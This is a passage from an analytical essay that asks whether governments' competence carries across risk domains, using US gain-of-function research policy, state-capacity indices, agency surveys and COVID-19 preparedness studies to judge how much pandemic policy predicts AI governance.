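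For a familiar government, the failure counts against its handling of AI only if the two domains share something beyond the general level. Both might leave safety to scientists who want to do the research, or the same legislative committee might neglect both. If the domain-specific parts have a correlation of 0.3, the failure lowers the chance from 34% to about 12%. The fall is steep because −1 is a very bad score for a government this capable.

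A correlation measured across countries is weak evidence about whether failures cluster within one country, such as the United States. Rich and peaceful states tend to do better than poor or war-torn ones at nearly everything, which produces a high correlation either way. Psychologists know this problem well. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives an example: faster people are often more accurate, but a person who tries to go faster becomes less accurate.

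*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* explains that if two kinds of performance depend on the same resource, people with more of it will tend to do better at both. Money could be such a resource for governments. A government with a large budget can afford both good laboratory inspectors and good AI evaluators, but within any one budget, hiring more inspectors may leave less for evaluators. Performance on the two risks would then be positively correlated across countries, even if the correlation within each country were zero or negative.

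Measures of government can diverge in this way too. *Marketplace of indicators* (Kołczyńska and Bürkner, 2021) compared four widely used indicators of the rule of law in 62 countries, with 14 to 21 years of data for each. Across countries, every pair of indicators correlated at 0.83 or more. Within countries over time, the average correlation was between 0.04 and 0.19 for five of the six pairs. The sixth pair reached 0.62, but those two indicators share much of their data. In Austria, one indicator showed the rule of law getting worse after 2010 while another showed it improving.

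This is only an analogy for pandemics and AI, because all four indicators are supposed to measure the same thing and measurement error easily hides small changes over time. But it shows that a correlation across countries can be badly misleading about what happens within one country.

### Tests that could settle it

The model suggests several ways to find out whether ρ is high or low, and whether the answer holds for a particular government.

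1. **Compare variation within governments with variation between them.** Researchers would rate many governments in many domains, after adjusting for how hard each domain is. In the model, the share of the variance that lies between governments is simply ρ, so if a third of it does, ρ is about 0.33. Gingerich took a related approach in *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem* (2012), using a survey of public employees in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile, and found that agencies within a country often differed more than whole public sectors did. Ratings by outsiders need care, because someone who admires a country in general may rate all its agencies highly and so make ρ look larger than it is.

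2. **Follow the same domain over time.** The domain-specific part mixes lasting skill with luck. If an agency does well decade after decade, the difference between it and its neighbours is probably real. If its results jump around as much as everyone else's, luck explains most of the low correlation between domains. That would still weaken the argument from pandemics to AI, but it would also mean that nobody can improve the odds much by choosing a good agency to run AI policy.

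3. **Pair cases within one government.** Each pair would consist of two risks that the same government faced in the same period, with difficulty ratings from people who don't know the outcomes. The number of reversals can then be set against the number expected by chance. To learn whether similar risks go wrong together, researchers could also compare pairs that share an agency or a type of opponent with pairs that share neither.

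4. **Make forecasts in advance.** Someone who believes in a strong general factor should be able to predict how a government will handle a new hazard from its overall record. Someone who doesn't will look at the agency, the interests and the rules in that domain. If both publish probabilities before the outcome, anyone can later check whose were better.

The last test also exposes inconsistent reasoning. A reader of Soares's post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked him whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the following year would noticeably change his estimate of how much a warning shot would help. In the model, a success raises the chance about as much as a failure lowers it. With ρ at 0.5, a score of −1 lowers the chance at t = 1 from 15.9% to 4.2%, and a score of +1 raises it to 28%. So if a new restriction would barely change someone's estimate, the absence of one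 should not have lowered it much either.

Another commenter there had set up a prediction market, which at the time gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. A market on how governments would react to such an event would have addressed the dispute more directly. The question would need clear wording, since people who disagree about what counts as a sane response will also disagree about who won.

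### Two ways to fool oneself

People can easily choose cases by how they turned out. Kokotajlo's request for three top examples is a sensible way to find out what governments can do at their best, but the list will contain successes even if they are rare. Starting from COVID-19 has the opposite problem, since it became the standard example largely because so many people thought governments had handled it badly.

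In the comments on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, LawrenceC suspected that many of the sane things large governments have done are not salient, and offered early environmental protection and the big welfare programmes as possible examples. People have little to remember when an agency prevents a disaster. Researchers can avoid most of this bias towards memorable cases by settling the list of risks before they look up the results. For example, they could take every hazard that a government named in an official register in a given year.

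The other mistake is to infer a problem's difficulty from the result. In the model, the outcome depends only on whether the score is above or below t, so raising every score and every difficulty by one point would leave the historical record unchanged. LawrenceC complained that the median country had responded much worse than the difficulty of COVID-19 would suggest, which makes sense only if he had some idea of that difficulty apart from the results.

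People can make the same mistake when explaining successes. When LawrenceC mentioned welfare and environmental programmes, Esben Kran answered that Bismarck had introduced social insurance to undermine socialism, and that the oil crises of the 1970s had pushed Denmark into wind power. Both explanations may be correct, and a strong incentive to act does make a problem easier. But governments also had strong incentives to act on pandemics. Someone who looks for incentives only where governments succeeded will conclude that they succeed only at easy problems.

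## Did governments fail to restrict gain-of-function research?

When Nate Soares wrote in October 2022 that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing" on gain-of-function research, the United States had no ban on it and sent only a few projects for special review. Since July 2026, federal policy has prohibited public funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Soares's claim is now a poor description of American policy, though it describes the world as a whole better. Even some scientists who wanted stricter rules dislike the new ones.

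### Rules made before the pandemic

American policy grew out of a dispute over bird flu research. In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals, in this case ferrets. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, a federal advisory board first recommended cutting details from the two papers describing the work, then voted in early 2012 to publish both in full. That year the government issued rules for "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results others could use to cause harm. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that bird flu researchers also voluntarily halted their work until January 2013, and that further federal policies followed a month later.

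The government's own pause followed a series of laboratory accidents. In June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its employees to anthrax. On 1 July, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storeroom at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and soon afterwards news broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. About 20 people, most of them academics, met that month in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a rigorous assessment of the research's risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, while hundreds signed a rival one expressing confidence in existing safety standards. A few months later, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and certain coronaviruses.

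These accidents were far smaller than COVID-19, yet a research pause followed within months, probably in part because a group of scientists had a request ready. In 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time, through an anonymous committee in the Department of Health and Human Services.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that NIH referred only four projects to the committee between 2018 and July 2025. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), three became acceptable after changes and the fourth received no funding. The number may be low because very little research met the definition, or because officials applied it too narrowly. In January 2023, GAO warned that the review policy was unclear and that gaps in it might let risky work go ahead without proper oversight.

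So there were some rules when Soares wrote. But they all predated the pandemic, and nobody can count them as a response to it.

### Three new policies in 26 months

COVID-19 and concern about American-funded coronavirus studies in Wuhan prompted the White House to issue a stricter policy on 6 May 2024. The policy would require special review for more studies, but it was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

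Both camps largely welcomed the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had helped organise the Cambridge meeting, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times*, and complained mainly that the public would learn too little about the reviews. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who worries about rules that impede useful research, also praised it, but thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. In January 2025, NIH set out how it would apply the policy. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, note that it ruled out federal funding for the covered research in China, Russia and five other countries.

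In May 2025, before the 2024 policy had had much time to work, President Trump ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready. NIH did so in June. Experts told *Science* that the order's wording was vague and too broad. Lipsitch cautiously supported it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

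The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research on biological agents if the research could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, although the White House is to set up a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

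A new review board must consider any study that might produce one of the seven outcomes before an agency can fund it. The agencies set up the board and receive its recommendations, so Bhattacharya was only partly right when he wrote elsewhere that they would no longer judge their own work. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

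The ban covers only publicly funded research. Institutions that receive federal funds for life sciences must report any privately funded work of this kind, but the policy only "strongly" encourages everyone else to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take an act of Congress.

Congress has considered several bills on gain-of-function research. In September 2024, a Senate committee approved, with support from both parties, a bill that would have moved decisions about this research from NIH to a panel appointed by the president. A Senate bill of February 2025 would have denied federal research grants to institutions that do certain kinds of gain-of-function work, and bills in both chambers in March 2025 proposed an independent board. The footnote shows that the gap was still open in July 2026. There is a related gap for companies that make DNA to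 order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the executive branch has designed a screening system for federally funded science, but covering other customers is up to Congress.

Without a statute, a later president can undo all of this. The 2014 pause lasted about three years, and the 2026 policy replaced the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 in a single paragraph.

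### Have the agencies carried it out?

NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, and they were still on hold the following summer, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. NIH has since paused at least several more.

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 2026, to create the permanent system's review board and 120 days, until November, to publish guidance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also gave mid-November as the planned start. But the policy's opening section allows 180 days for the guidance, which runs into January 2027. It is unclear whether the agencies met the two earlier dates.

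A missed deadline would not let the research resume, however. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until the agency has set its own requirements, so a delay would prolong the pause. The usual worry is the opposite, that nobody will carry out an announced restriction.

### No global ban

Soares spoke of worldwide bans, and little has changed internationally. The American policy "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, but that is much weaker than a treaty.

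GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compared published American guidance with that of ten other members of the G20 group of large economies. Most of the ten had general rules on laboratory safety that resembled the American ones at least in part. Far fewer matched the extra American precautions for the most dangerous agents and research. Canada had comparable language on seven of the nine topics these precautions cover, and Australia and China on six each. China's written precautions were closer to the American ones than the European Union's were, even though China is one of the countries where the United States refuses to fund such research. The European Union was closer on the general rules.

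GAO looked only at documents and did not check whether anyone enforced them, so a country's laboratories may be more or less careful than its rules suggest. The comparison also did not cover bans. It does show that in early 2026 many important research countries had not yet published the kind of precautions the United States had before its ban.

### What the research was good for

Soares described the opposition as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". That number may be close for the riskiest experiments. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who sat on the board that considered the bird flu papers, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do such work, a handful of them in the United States. But many more scientists defend it, including the hundreds who signed the 2014 statement.

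Defenders of the research point partly to its benefits. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the bird flu studies, argued that the work had shown why countries should keep stocks of bird flu vaccine. The virologist Vincent Racaniello thought nobody could predict where the next good result would come from.

Lipsitch doubted that laboratory findings reliably predict what happens in nature. He cited a mutation that crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory but later gave it an advantage as the strain evolved in the wild. A drug-resistant virus that spread worldwide carried the same mutation. In 2014, Lipsitch and a co-author argued that safer methods could supply the information scientists wanted, but Kawaoka disagreed.

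Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, seven agreed that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of the seven called the advances incremental. Four of the eight thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments, including for COVID-19, and the other four disagreed. According to two papers in GAO's review, past studies of this kind had not directly led to any medical product.

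Most basic research would fail the "directly" test too, but most of it can't start a pandemic, so it seems fair to demand more of these experiments. GAO's sources broadly agreed that the work poses risks. None identified an outbreak that it had definitely caused, although one of the eight experts believed that it had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The virologists' other complaint, that broad rules also restrict harmless work, has better evidence. After the 2014 pause, officials delayed one of Christopher Brooke's grants for a few months, although he described the flu strain involved as low-risk. Andrew Pekosz had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu. Another team applied in February 2022 for funding to study mutations that had already arisen naturally in the COVID-19 virus. It was turned down in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after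 so long.

The 2025 freeze looks like a larger version of the same mistake. About half of the 40 paused projects involved tuberculosis, which experts do not usually consider a pandemic threat because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Even someone who sees no value in the riskiest experiments could object to pausing these projects. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports strong oversight but warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

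### The $30 billion that disappeared

Soares has a stronger case when he complains that governments were neglecting the things that would help, such as vaccine infrastructure. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but that money was gone by the time the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

A commenter on Soares's post blamed the loss on a lack of grassroots support. The commenter argued that the people lobbying for preparedness had enough connections in the administration to get the money proposed, but too little power to protect it from competing interests, and that the administration could probably have pressed congressional leaders harder. Another commenter replied that smaller sums, such as $0.5 billion and $2 billion, still seemed to be on offer, and would count getting them as a significant win.

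Preparedness funding would have protected people against both natural and laboratory-made viruses, but it failed because too few people cared about it. The research ban, which helps only against laboratory accidents and misuse, had angry supporters. By 2021, according to Undark, suspicion of a cover-up over the origins of COVID-19 had made laboratory safety a partisan issue. The ban also costs the Treasury very little. So the pandemic did move the government to act, but perhaps more on what was cheap and popular than on what would protect people most.

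### A late success or a clumsy one?

The American record since 2022 is in some respects a "late success". The ban came about five and a half years after early 2021, when Soares was urging people to work on biological risks. That is slightly faster than the six to ten years one commenter gave as normal for a major American reform. The ban applies only to federally funded research, but this limit matters less than it seems because NIH has historically paid for most of the American work in question.

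It is much more doubtful that this was a sane response. The tuberculosis projects suggest that the suspension was too broad, and the new policy's definitions leave officials a great deal of discretion. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for over a decade, said that the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Better guidance or a sensible review board could still fix much of this.

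The 2024 policy is the better candidate for a sane response. People who had argued about the research for ten years mostly approved of the policy, which focused on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Nobody knows how well it would have worked, because the next administration ordered its replacement a year after its release. On this reading, the United States found a reasonable answer four years after the pandemic began but failed to keep it.

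### Should the later events change anyone's mind?

In 2022 a reader asked Soares whether a new restriction within a year would change his estimate. By October 2023 the government had produced only a proposal, so Soares's side was right on the question's exact terms. But the one-year limit was arbitrary, and someone who lowered their expectations of governments because there was no restriction should raise them at least a little now that there is one.

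The simple model of general and domain-specific competence shows roughly how much a better record on virus research would raise the chance of success on AI. Suppose that record deserves an average score of 0 instead of the −1 assumed earlier. If scores in different domains have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of success at an AI problem of difficulty 1 rises from 4.2% to about 12%. If the correlation is 0.2, it rises only from 11% to about 15%. At difficulty 2 and a correlation of 0.5, it rises from 0.2% to about 1%, so someone who thinks AGI is at least that difficult can accept the whole history and remain pessimistic.

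Pessimists can also point to the delay, since a response that takes more than five years is of little use against a hazard that develops faster. And the careful advisers Soares had in mind may not deserve credit for the ban. Lipsitch and his allies had pressed for stricter rules since 2014, but the strictest ones came after a partisan fight, from an administration that many of the relevant scientists distrusted. Jan Kulveit expected governments to react to AI in a way that might be helpful, harmful or random. His expectation fits these events better than either the view that governments do "approximately nothing" or the hope that they follow good advice.

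Some of the evidence also supports optimists. The US government overrode organised scientific opposition, which was larger than Soares had suggested, though still far weaker than the AI industry. It also stopped funding "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which could in theory threaten all life. According to 虎嗅网, no government has yet outlawed such research, and some scientists consider a ban premature. Nobody has made such a microbe, so the United States acted on this danger without a warning shot. The research was presumably easy to give up, because few people have anything to lose from it yet.

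## Are competent governments competent across the board?

How much the record on virus research should affect forecasts about AI depends on ρ, the correlation between governments' scores in different risk domains. Nobody seems to have measured ρ directly. Political scientists have come closest by rating countries on many functions and by surveying agencies within a few countries. The country ratings point to a strong general factor, while the agency surveys mostly point to a weaker one.

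### One score for a whole state

A latent variable is a quantity we can't observe directly but that affects things we can. Physical fitness is an example. No single instrument measures it, but a doctor can time a patient on a staircase, take a resting pulse and count press-ups. If people who do well on one test usually do well on the others, a statistician can estimate a single fitness score that accounts for most of the pattern. If stair times and pulse are correlated but press-up counts aren't correlated with either, the statistician needs two scores, perhaps one for the heart and one for the arms.

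Hanson and Sigman applied this idea to states. They expected to find three kinds of capacity: extractive (raising revenue), coercive (keeping order and defending the territory) and administrative (running a competent civil service). They collected 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, ranging from tax revenue and the number of soldiers to expert ratings of the bureaucracy. Half of the country-years had data for 12 indicators or fewer. They modeled each indicator as a hidden score multiplied by a weight, plus an error, and estimated the scores and weights that best fit all the data together.

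Hanson and Sigman ran the search with one, two and three hidden scores. Each search starts from several points, and its result can be trusted only if all the runs reach the same answer. The runs consistently agreed when there was one score but typically didn't when there were two or three, so Hanson and Sigman published a single estimate for each country and year. They think the three kinds of capacity support one another. For instance, an army needs tax revenue, and tax collectors need good records and someone who can enforce payment.

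Some indicators follow the overall score much more closely than others.

| Indicator | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| World Bank rating of the statistical system | 0.83 |
| Expert rating of the bureaucracy | 0.81 |
| Military spending per person | 0.70 |
| Tax revenue as a share of the economy | 0.66 |
| Frequency of censuses | 0.59 |
| Soldiers per 1,000 people | 0.26 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people | 0.03 |

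We can roughly estimate ρ from these figures. The median correlation between the 21 indicators and the overall score is 0.67, ignoring the sign. If the indicators shared only one hidden score, two typical indicators would have a correlation of about 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.45, with each other. That is close to the 0.5 used in the earlier examples. The estimate may be too high, because each indicator was used to produce the overall score and several indicators describe nearly the same thing. Errors in the indicators, however, lower the estimate.

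The overall score also predicts outcomes that weren't used to calculate it. Hanson and Sigman used data from an experiment in which other researchers sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the local post office to return them. About 60% came back, after an average of 228 days. Among countries with similar incomes, one extra point of capacity (roughly one standard deviation) went with 21 percentage points more letters returned and a wait 69 days shorter. A post office has little to do with an army or a tax authority, so this is decent evidence for a general factor. But capacity and income together explained only 45% of the variation in how many letters came back.

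After adjustment for a country's starting income, level of democracy and tax revenue, each extra point in its 1960 score also predicted about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births, five more years of life expectancy and 1.5 more hospital beds per 1,000 people in 2010. General competence seems to change slowly. Most countries with high scores in 1975 still had them in 2015, although scores rose a lot in Uganda, Bolivia and Rwanda and fell in Somalia, Libya and Venezuela.

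### What the score leaves out

None of the 21 indicators concerns a rare or unfamiliar hazard. Most states have collected taxes and counted their people for generations, but with a new virus or technology, officials must recognise a danger they haven't met before. We may learn little about their ability to do so from how well the country collects taxes.

Hanson and Sigman's measure also deliberately leaves out political choice. If capacity has a general factor, then governments that can carry out one kind of policy can probably carry out others. But a government with good judgment about floods may still have poor judgment about viruses, and Soares's complaint about gain-of-function research was mostly about judgment.

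The failure to find a second or third score also doesn't prove that only one exists. When runs of the search end in different places, the data don't contain enough information to separate the scores. This can happen because there is only one score, or because the indicators are too patchy and imprecise. Hanson and Sigman did obtain additional factors with an older form of the analysis, but these had no clear relationship to extractive, coercive or administrative capacity.

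The numbers of soldiers and police are only weakly related to the overall score. Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak or war-torn states hire more of them, that training and equipment matter more than numbers, or that their score misses part of coercive capacity. If the last explanation is right, state capacity has more than one dimension. This could matter for a country like Belarus, whose government keeps tight control but has a poor reputation for impartial administration. Its rank depends heavily on whether a measure gives more weight to order or to honest officials.

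### Do experts rate the agency or the country?

Six of the seven indicators that fit the overall score best are expert ratings, and four of those six come from two organisations. Such ratings can be subject to a halo effect, in which an expert's admiration for a country raises the marks for all its agencies. Hanson and Sigman similarly note that analysts for one of their sources may have judged bureaucracies partly by how well the economy was doing.

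Researchers have argued about this problem for years in connection with the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a set of World Bank country ratings. The indicators cover six topics: corruption, the rule of law, government effectiveness, the quality of regulation, political stability, and the public's voice in government. They combine the opinions of experts, businesses and households from dozens of sources.

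Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?*, tested whether the six indicators measure different things and concluded that all six appeared to measure the same broad concept. This could support the idea of a general factor of competence, in which countries that control corruption also tend to regulate well. But a halo effect would produce the same result.

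Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), who produce the indicators, sharply criticized that article in a published response. They compared the problem to the link between education and earnings. Graduates earn more, but you can't tell from the correlation alone whether university taught them useful skills or whether clever people both go to university and earn well. Similarly, public accountability might reduce corruption, corruption might weaken accountability, or good government in general might improve both. Any of the three would produce a high correlation.

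This argument supports the indicators, but it also weakens the evidence for a general factor. Honest courts might improve regulation by letting companies challenge bad rules. If that were the only link between the two, their ratings would be highly correlated even without an underlying competence that also extends to pandemics or AI. So even real correlations between familiar functions may not predict how well a government would perform an unfamiliar one.

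Two of the same researchers, Kaufmann and Kraay, later tested whether the sources make similar mistakes. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), they reasoned that commercial rating firms might copy each other but would be less likely to share errors with surveys of business managers. They compared four firms and two surveys in each year since 2005. On five of the six topics, the firms agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the managers. The firms' agreement also hadn't grown over time, as it probably would have if they had been adjusting their ratings to match. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence "suggestive, not conclusive". The test wouldn't detect a mistake that analysts and managers both make, for example because both have read that a country is booming.

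The test also compared different organisations' ratings of the same topic. A general factor, however, depends on whether ratings of different topics are correlated, and many of the same organisations rate several topics. Kaufmann and Kraay concede that assuming independent errors is no longer plausible when comparing ratings across topics, which is one of their reasons for never combining the six indicators into a single index. The World Bank kept that policy when it revised the method. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that the correlations between topics partly reflect shared sources rather than true relationships.

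The ratings are also a poor record of particular events because they change so slowly. Kaufmann and Kraay report that only 0.2% of year-to-year changes, and 13% of changes over the whole period from 1996 to 2023, were statistically significant by their standard. A government could respond very well to one hazard and very badly to another without its ratings changing noticeably.

### Thirty agencies in three countries

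Surveys of officials avoid some of these problems because respondents know their own workplace. In *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem*, the political scientist Daniel Gingerich used his survey of 2,858 public employees in 30 agencies, with 14 in Bolivia, ten in Brazil and six in Chile. The agencies included central banks, customs and tax services, road builders, land reform institutes and financial regulators. Samples ranged from 16 people at Bolivia's agrarian regulator to 200 at Brazil's central bank.

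Gingerich picked countries whose bureaucracies had very different reputations. He doubted that a wider gap was practical, because countries further apart in reputation would also differ too much in language, culture and civil service organisation to compare fairly. His choice gave national differences a good chance to show up, which makes it more striking that agencies within a country often differed more than the countries did.

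He also compared agencies that do the same job in different countries, such as the customs services and bank regulators of Bolivia and Chile, and the land reform institutes of Bolivia and Brazil. A country's reputation was a poor guide to how these agencies differed. Knowing that Chile has a better civil service than Bolivia isn't enough to safely conclude how much better its customs service is, or perhaps even whether it is better.

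Gingerich's survey supports a value below 0.5 for ρ, the share of the variation that lies between governments, but three countries are too few to estimate it precisely. The survey also measured agencies' capacity, not their results. And because each agency has its own staff, some of the variation reflects who happened to answer, particularly in the small samples.

### Islands of excellence in Brazil

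Brazil has attracted more of this research than most countries, partly because of its old reputation for "pockets of efficiency", a few professional agencies in an otherwise weak bureaucracy. In *State capacity, bureaucratic politicization, and corruption in the Brazilian State*, Bersch, Praça and Taylor (2017) used data on more than 326,000 civil servants to score federal agencies on capacity, autonomy and political party dominance, then examined how these scores were related to corruption. They chose corruption because it can occur in any agency, whereas a central bank and a road department have few other results in common.

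Later surveys complicate the idea of a few good agencies among many bad ones. *Do State capacity dimensions differently affect policy areas' performance?* (Cavalcante and Pereira, 2022) uses answers from 3,226 federal civil servants, collected between May and July 2018. It groups the ministries and agencies into five policy areas: the core of government, infrastructure, economic development, security and citizenship, and social and environmental policy. It compares these areas on merit-based hiring and promotion, autonomy, resources, skills, outside relationships and accountability.

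Cavalcante and Pereira found smaller differences between policy areas than they had expected. They suggest that Brazil had strengthened its civil service broadly in the preceding years, so professional staff were no longer concentrated in a few favoured agencies. The areas differed most clearly in resources, but even there the published test statistic implies that policy area accounted for only about 1% of the variation in officials' answers. For performance, as rated by the officials, the figure was between 1% and 2%.

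Those percentages probably understate the differences between policy areas. Colleagues in the same office often disagree about how well it works, and their disagreements count as variation within a policy area. Each area also combines very different organisations. The security and citizenship area could contain one excellent agency and one terrible one and still have an ordinary average. Gingerich's result concerned single agencies, so the two surveys conflict less than they first appear to.

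Capacity and performance didn't always go together. Officials in security and citizenship gave their organisations the lowest ratings for resources and skills, but the highest for performance. Perhaps they had easier goals or more pride in their work. Cavalcante and Pereira also cite earlier research on Brazilian infrastructure agencies, which had highly professional staff but delivered projects very poorly. A forecast of an agency's results can therefore be wrong even when its capacity has been measured correctly.

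*The Variation of Bureaucratic Capacities in the Brazilian Federal Public Administration* uses the same 2018 survey but compares 36 organisations. Where more staff saw hiring and promotion as merit-based, more staff also considered their organisation innovative and resistant to corruption. Organisations whose staff had more autonomy seemed more effective. Capacity varied between organisations, but policy area didn't explain the differences, and no organisation qualified as an island of excellence.

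The last finding is weaker than it sounds because the study looked for such islands with correspondence analysis, which maps how each organisation's profile differs from the average profile. An agency that scores high on everything has much the same profile as one that scores low on everything, so both end up near the centre. The map is better at showing when an agency is unusually strong on one quality relative to its others. For instance, many of the organisations closest to the point for resisting corruption were far from the points for innovation and effectiveness. If an agency can be honest but slow to innovate, even a single agency may be competent in some respects and not in others.

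All of this evidence from the 2018 survey is also limited because only 21% of the questionnaires came back and officials judged their own workplaces. Those in a mediocre agency may not know how much better another one is.

### The price of the same pen

In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) examined prices, which are harder to dispute than opinions, in 16 million purchases by public bodies in Russia between 2011 and 2016. They used the wording of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow groups, so they could compare what a school, a hospital and a ministry paid for the same kind of item. One federal law governed all the larger purchases, and the buyers' task was simply to get a low price within its rules.

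About 39% of the variation in prices came from the buyers, roughly half of it from individual procurement officers and the rest from the organisations they bought for. Best and colleagues could separate the two because many officers worked with several organisations and many organisations used several officers. When an organisation switched to a more effective officer, its prices dropped sharply. The researchers estimate that raising the worst quarter of buyers to the 75th percentile of effectiveness would save about $10 billion a year.

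This is strong evidence that performance varies within a government, because the country, the law and the task were the same. It is only indirect evidence about differences between risk domains, because a government whose buyers differ widely at one task could still have good and bad officials spread evenly across domains, with the same average quality in each.

One result suggests that competence isn't entirely specific to each task, at least among individuals. Buyers who paid lower prices also tended to have fewer delays, cost overruns and renegotiated contracts, so they weren't saving money by accepting worse service.

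The effects of a policy also depended on who carried it out. During part of each year, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers of certain goods by paying winning sellers of foreign goods only 85% of their bid. This lowered prices by about 12% among the least effective quarter of buyers, apparently because it encouraged more local firms to compete. It lowered them by only 0.7% among the most effective quarter, and prices rose for some of the best buyers. A rule that works well in one agency may therefore do little good, or some harm, in a more effective one.

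### A national list of trouble spots

The High-Risk List from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the closest thing the United States has to a survey that rates every agency on how well it handles risks. It covers federal activities that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need a major overhaul. GAO updates the list about every two years. The February 2025 edition has 38 entries, including a new one for the delivery of disaster assistance.

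Different parts of the US government have moved in opposite directions on the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) High-Risk List. In January 2022, GAO added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies, after years of warnings about the department's coordination. In 2023, it removed the 2020 census, which other officials had carried out during the COVID-19 pandemic. To leave the list, an activity has to satisfy GAO on leadership, capacity, planning, monitoring and actual progress. A single national level of competence can't easily explain both decisions, although a census and an epidemic differ greatly in difficulty.

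The list can't provide an estimate of ρ, because it leaves out activities that go well and GAO tends to choose large programmes where failure would be expensive. It is more useful for checking a particular agency before giving it a new job. If Congress wanted the health department to lead the response to AI-assisted biological threats, the department's place on the list would be a better reason for concern than the government's general reputation.

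### Did the scores predict COVID-19?

The pandemic was an unusually good test of forecasting, because experts had rated countries' preparedness shortly before it began. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries a score out of 100, based on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, the strength of their health systems, and some broader political and social risks. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54.

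The United States went on to report more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, and Britain had one of the highest death rates in western Europe in the first year. New Zealand had very few deaths in the first two years. The index became famous because its rankings did not match these outcomes, but three countries prove little, and New Zealand had the advantage of being a remote group of islands.

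Early comparisons of many countries often found that better-prepared countries had more reported COVID-19 cases and deaths. This is partly because a country with good laboratories finds more infections, and one with good records counts more of its deaths. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. Comparisons that don't adjust for these differences can therefore make preparedness look harmful.

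*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a *Lancet* study by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, tried to remove these distortions. It covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021 and used estimates of total infections instead of reported cases. It also adjusted for age and other conditions that governments couldn't quickly change. Age alone explained nearly half of the variation in the share of infected people who died.

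After these adjustments, the preparedness scores still had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. But countries with more trust in government, more trust between people, or less corruption had fewer infections. If these links were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%. Doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%.

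The study counts against the preparedness index but not against the idea of a general factor, because corruption affects a whole government and it predicted infections better than the index did. Liang, Tseng and colleagues had reported a similar result early in the pandemic, in *Covid-19 mortality is negatively associated with test number and government effectiveness* (2020). They used the World Bank's government effectiveness ratings for 169 countries and reported deaths, which are a weak measure for the reasons already given. Trust between people is harder to interpret, since it may be a trait of a society more than of its government.

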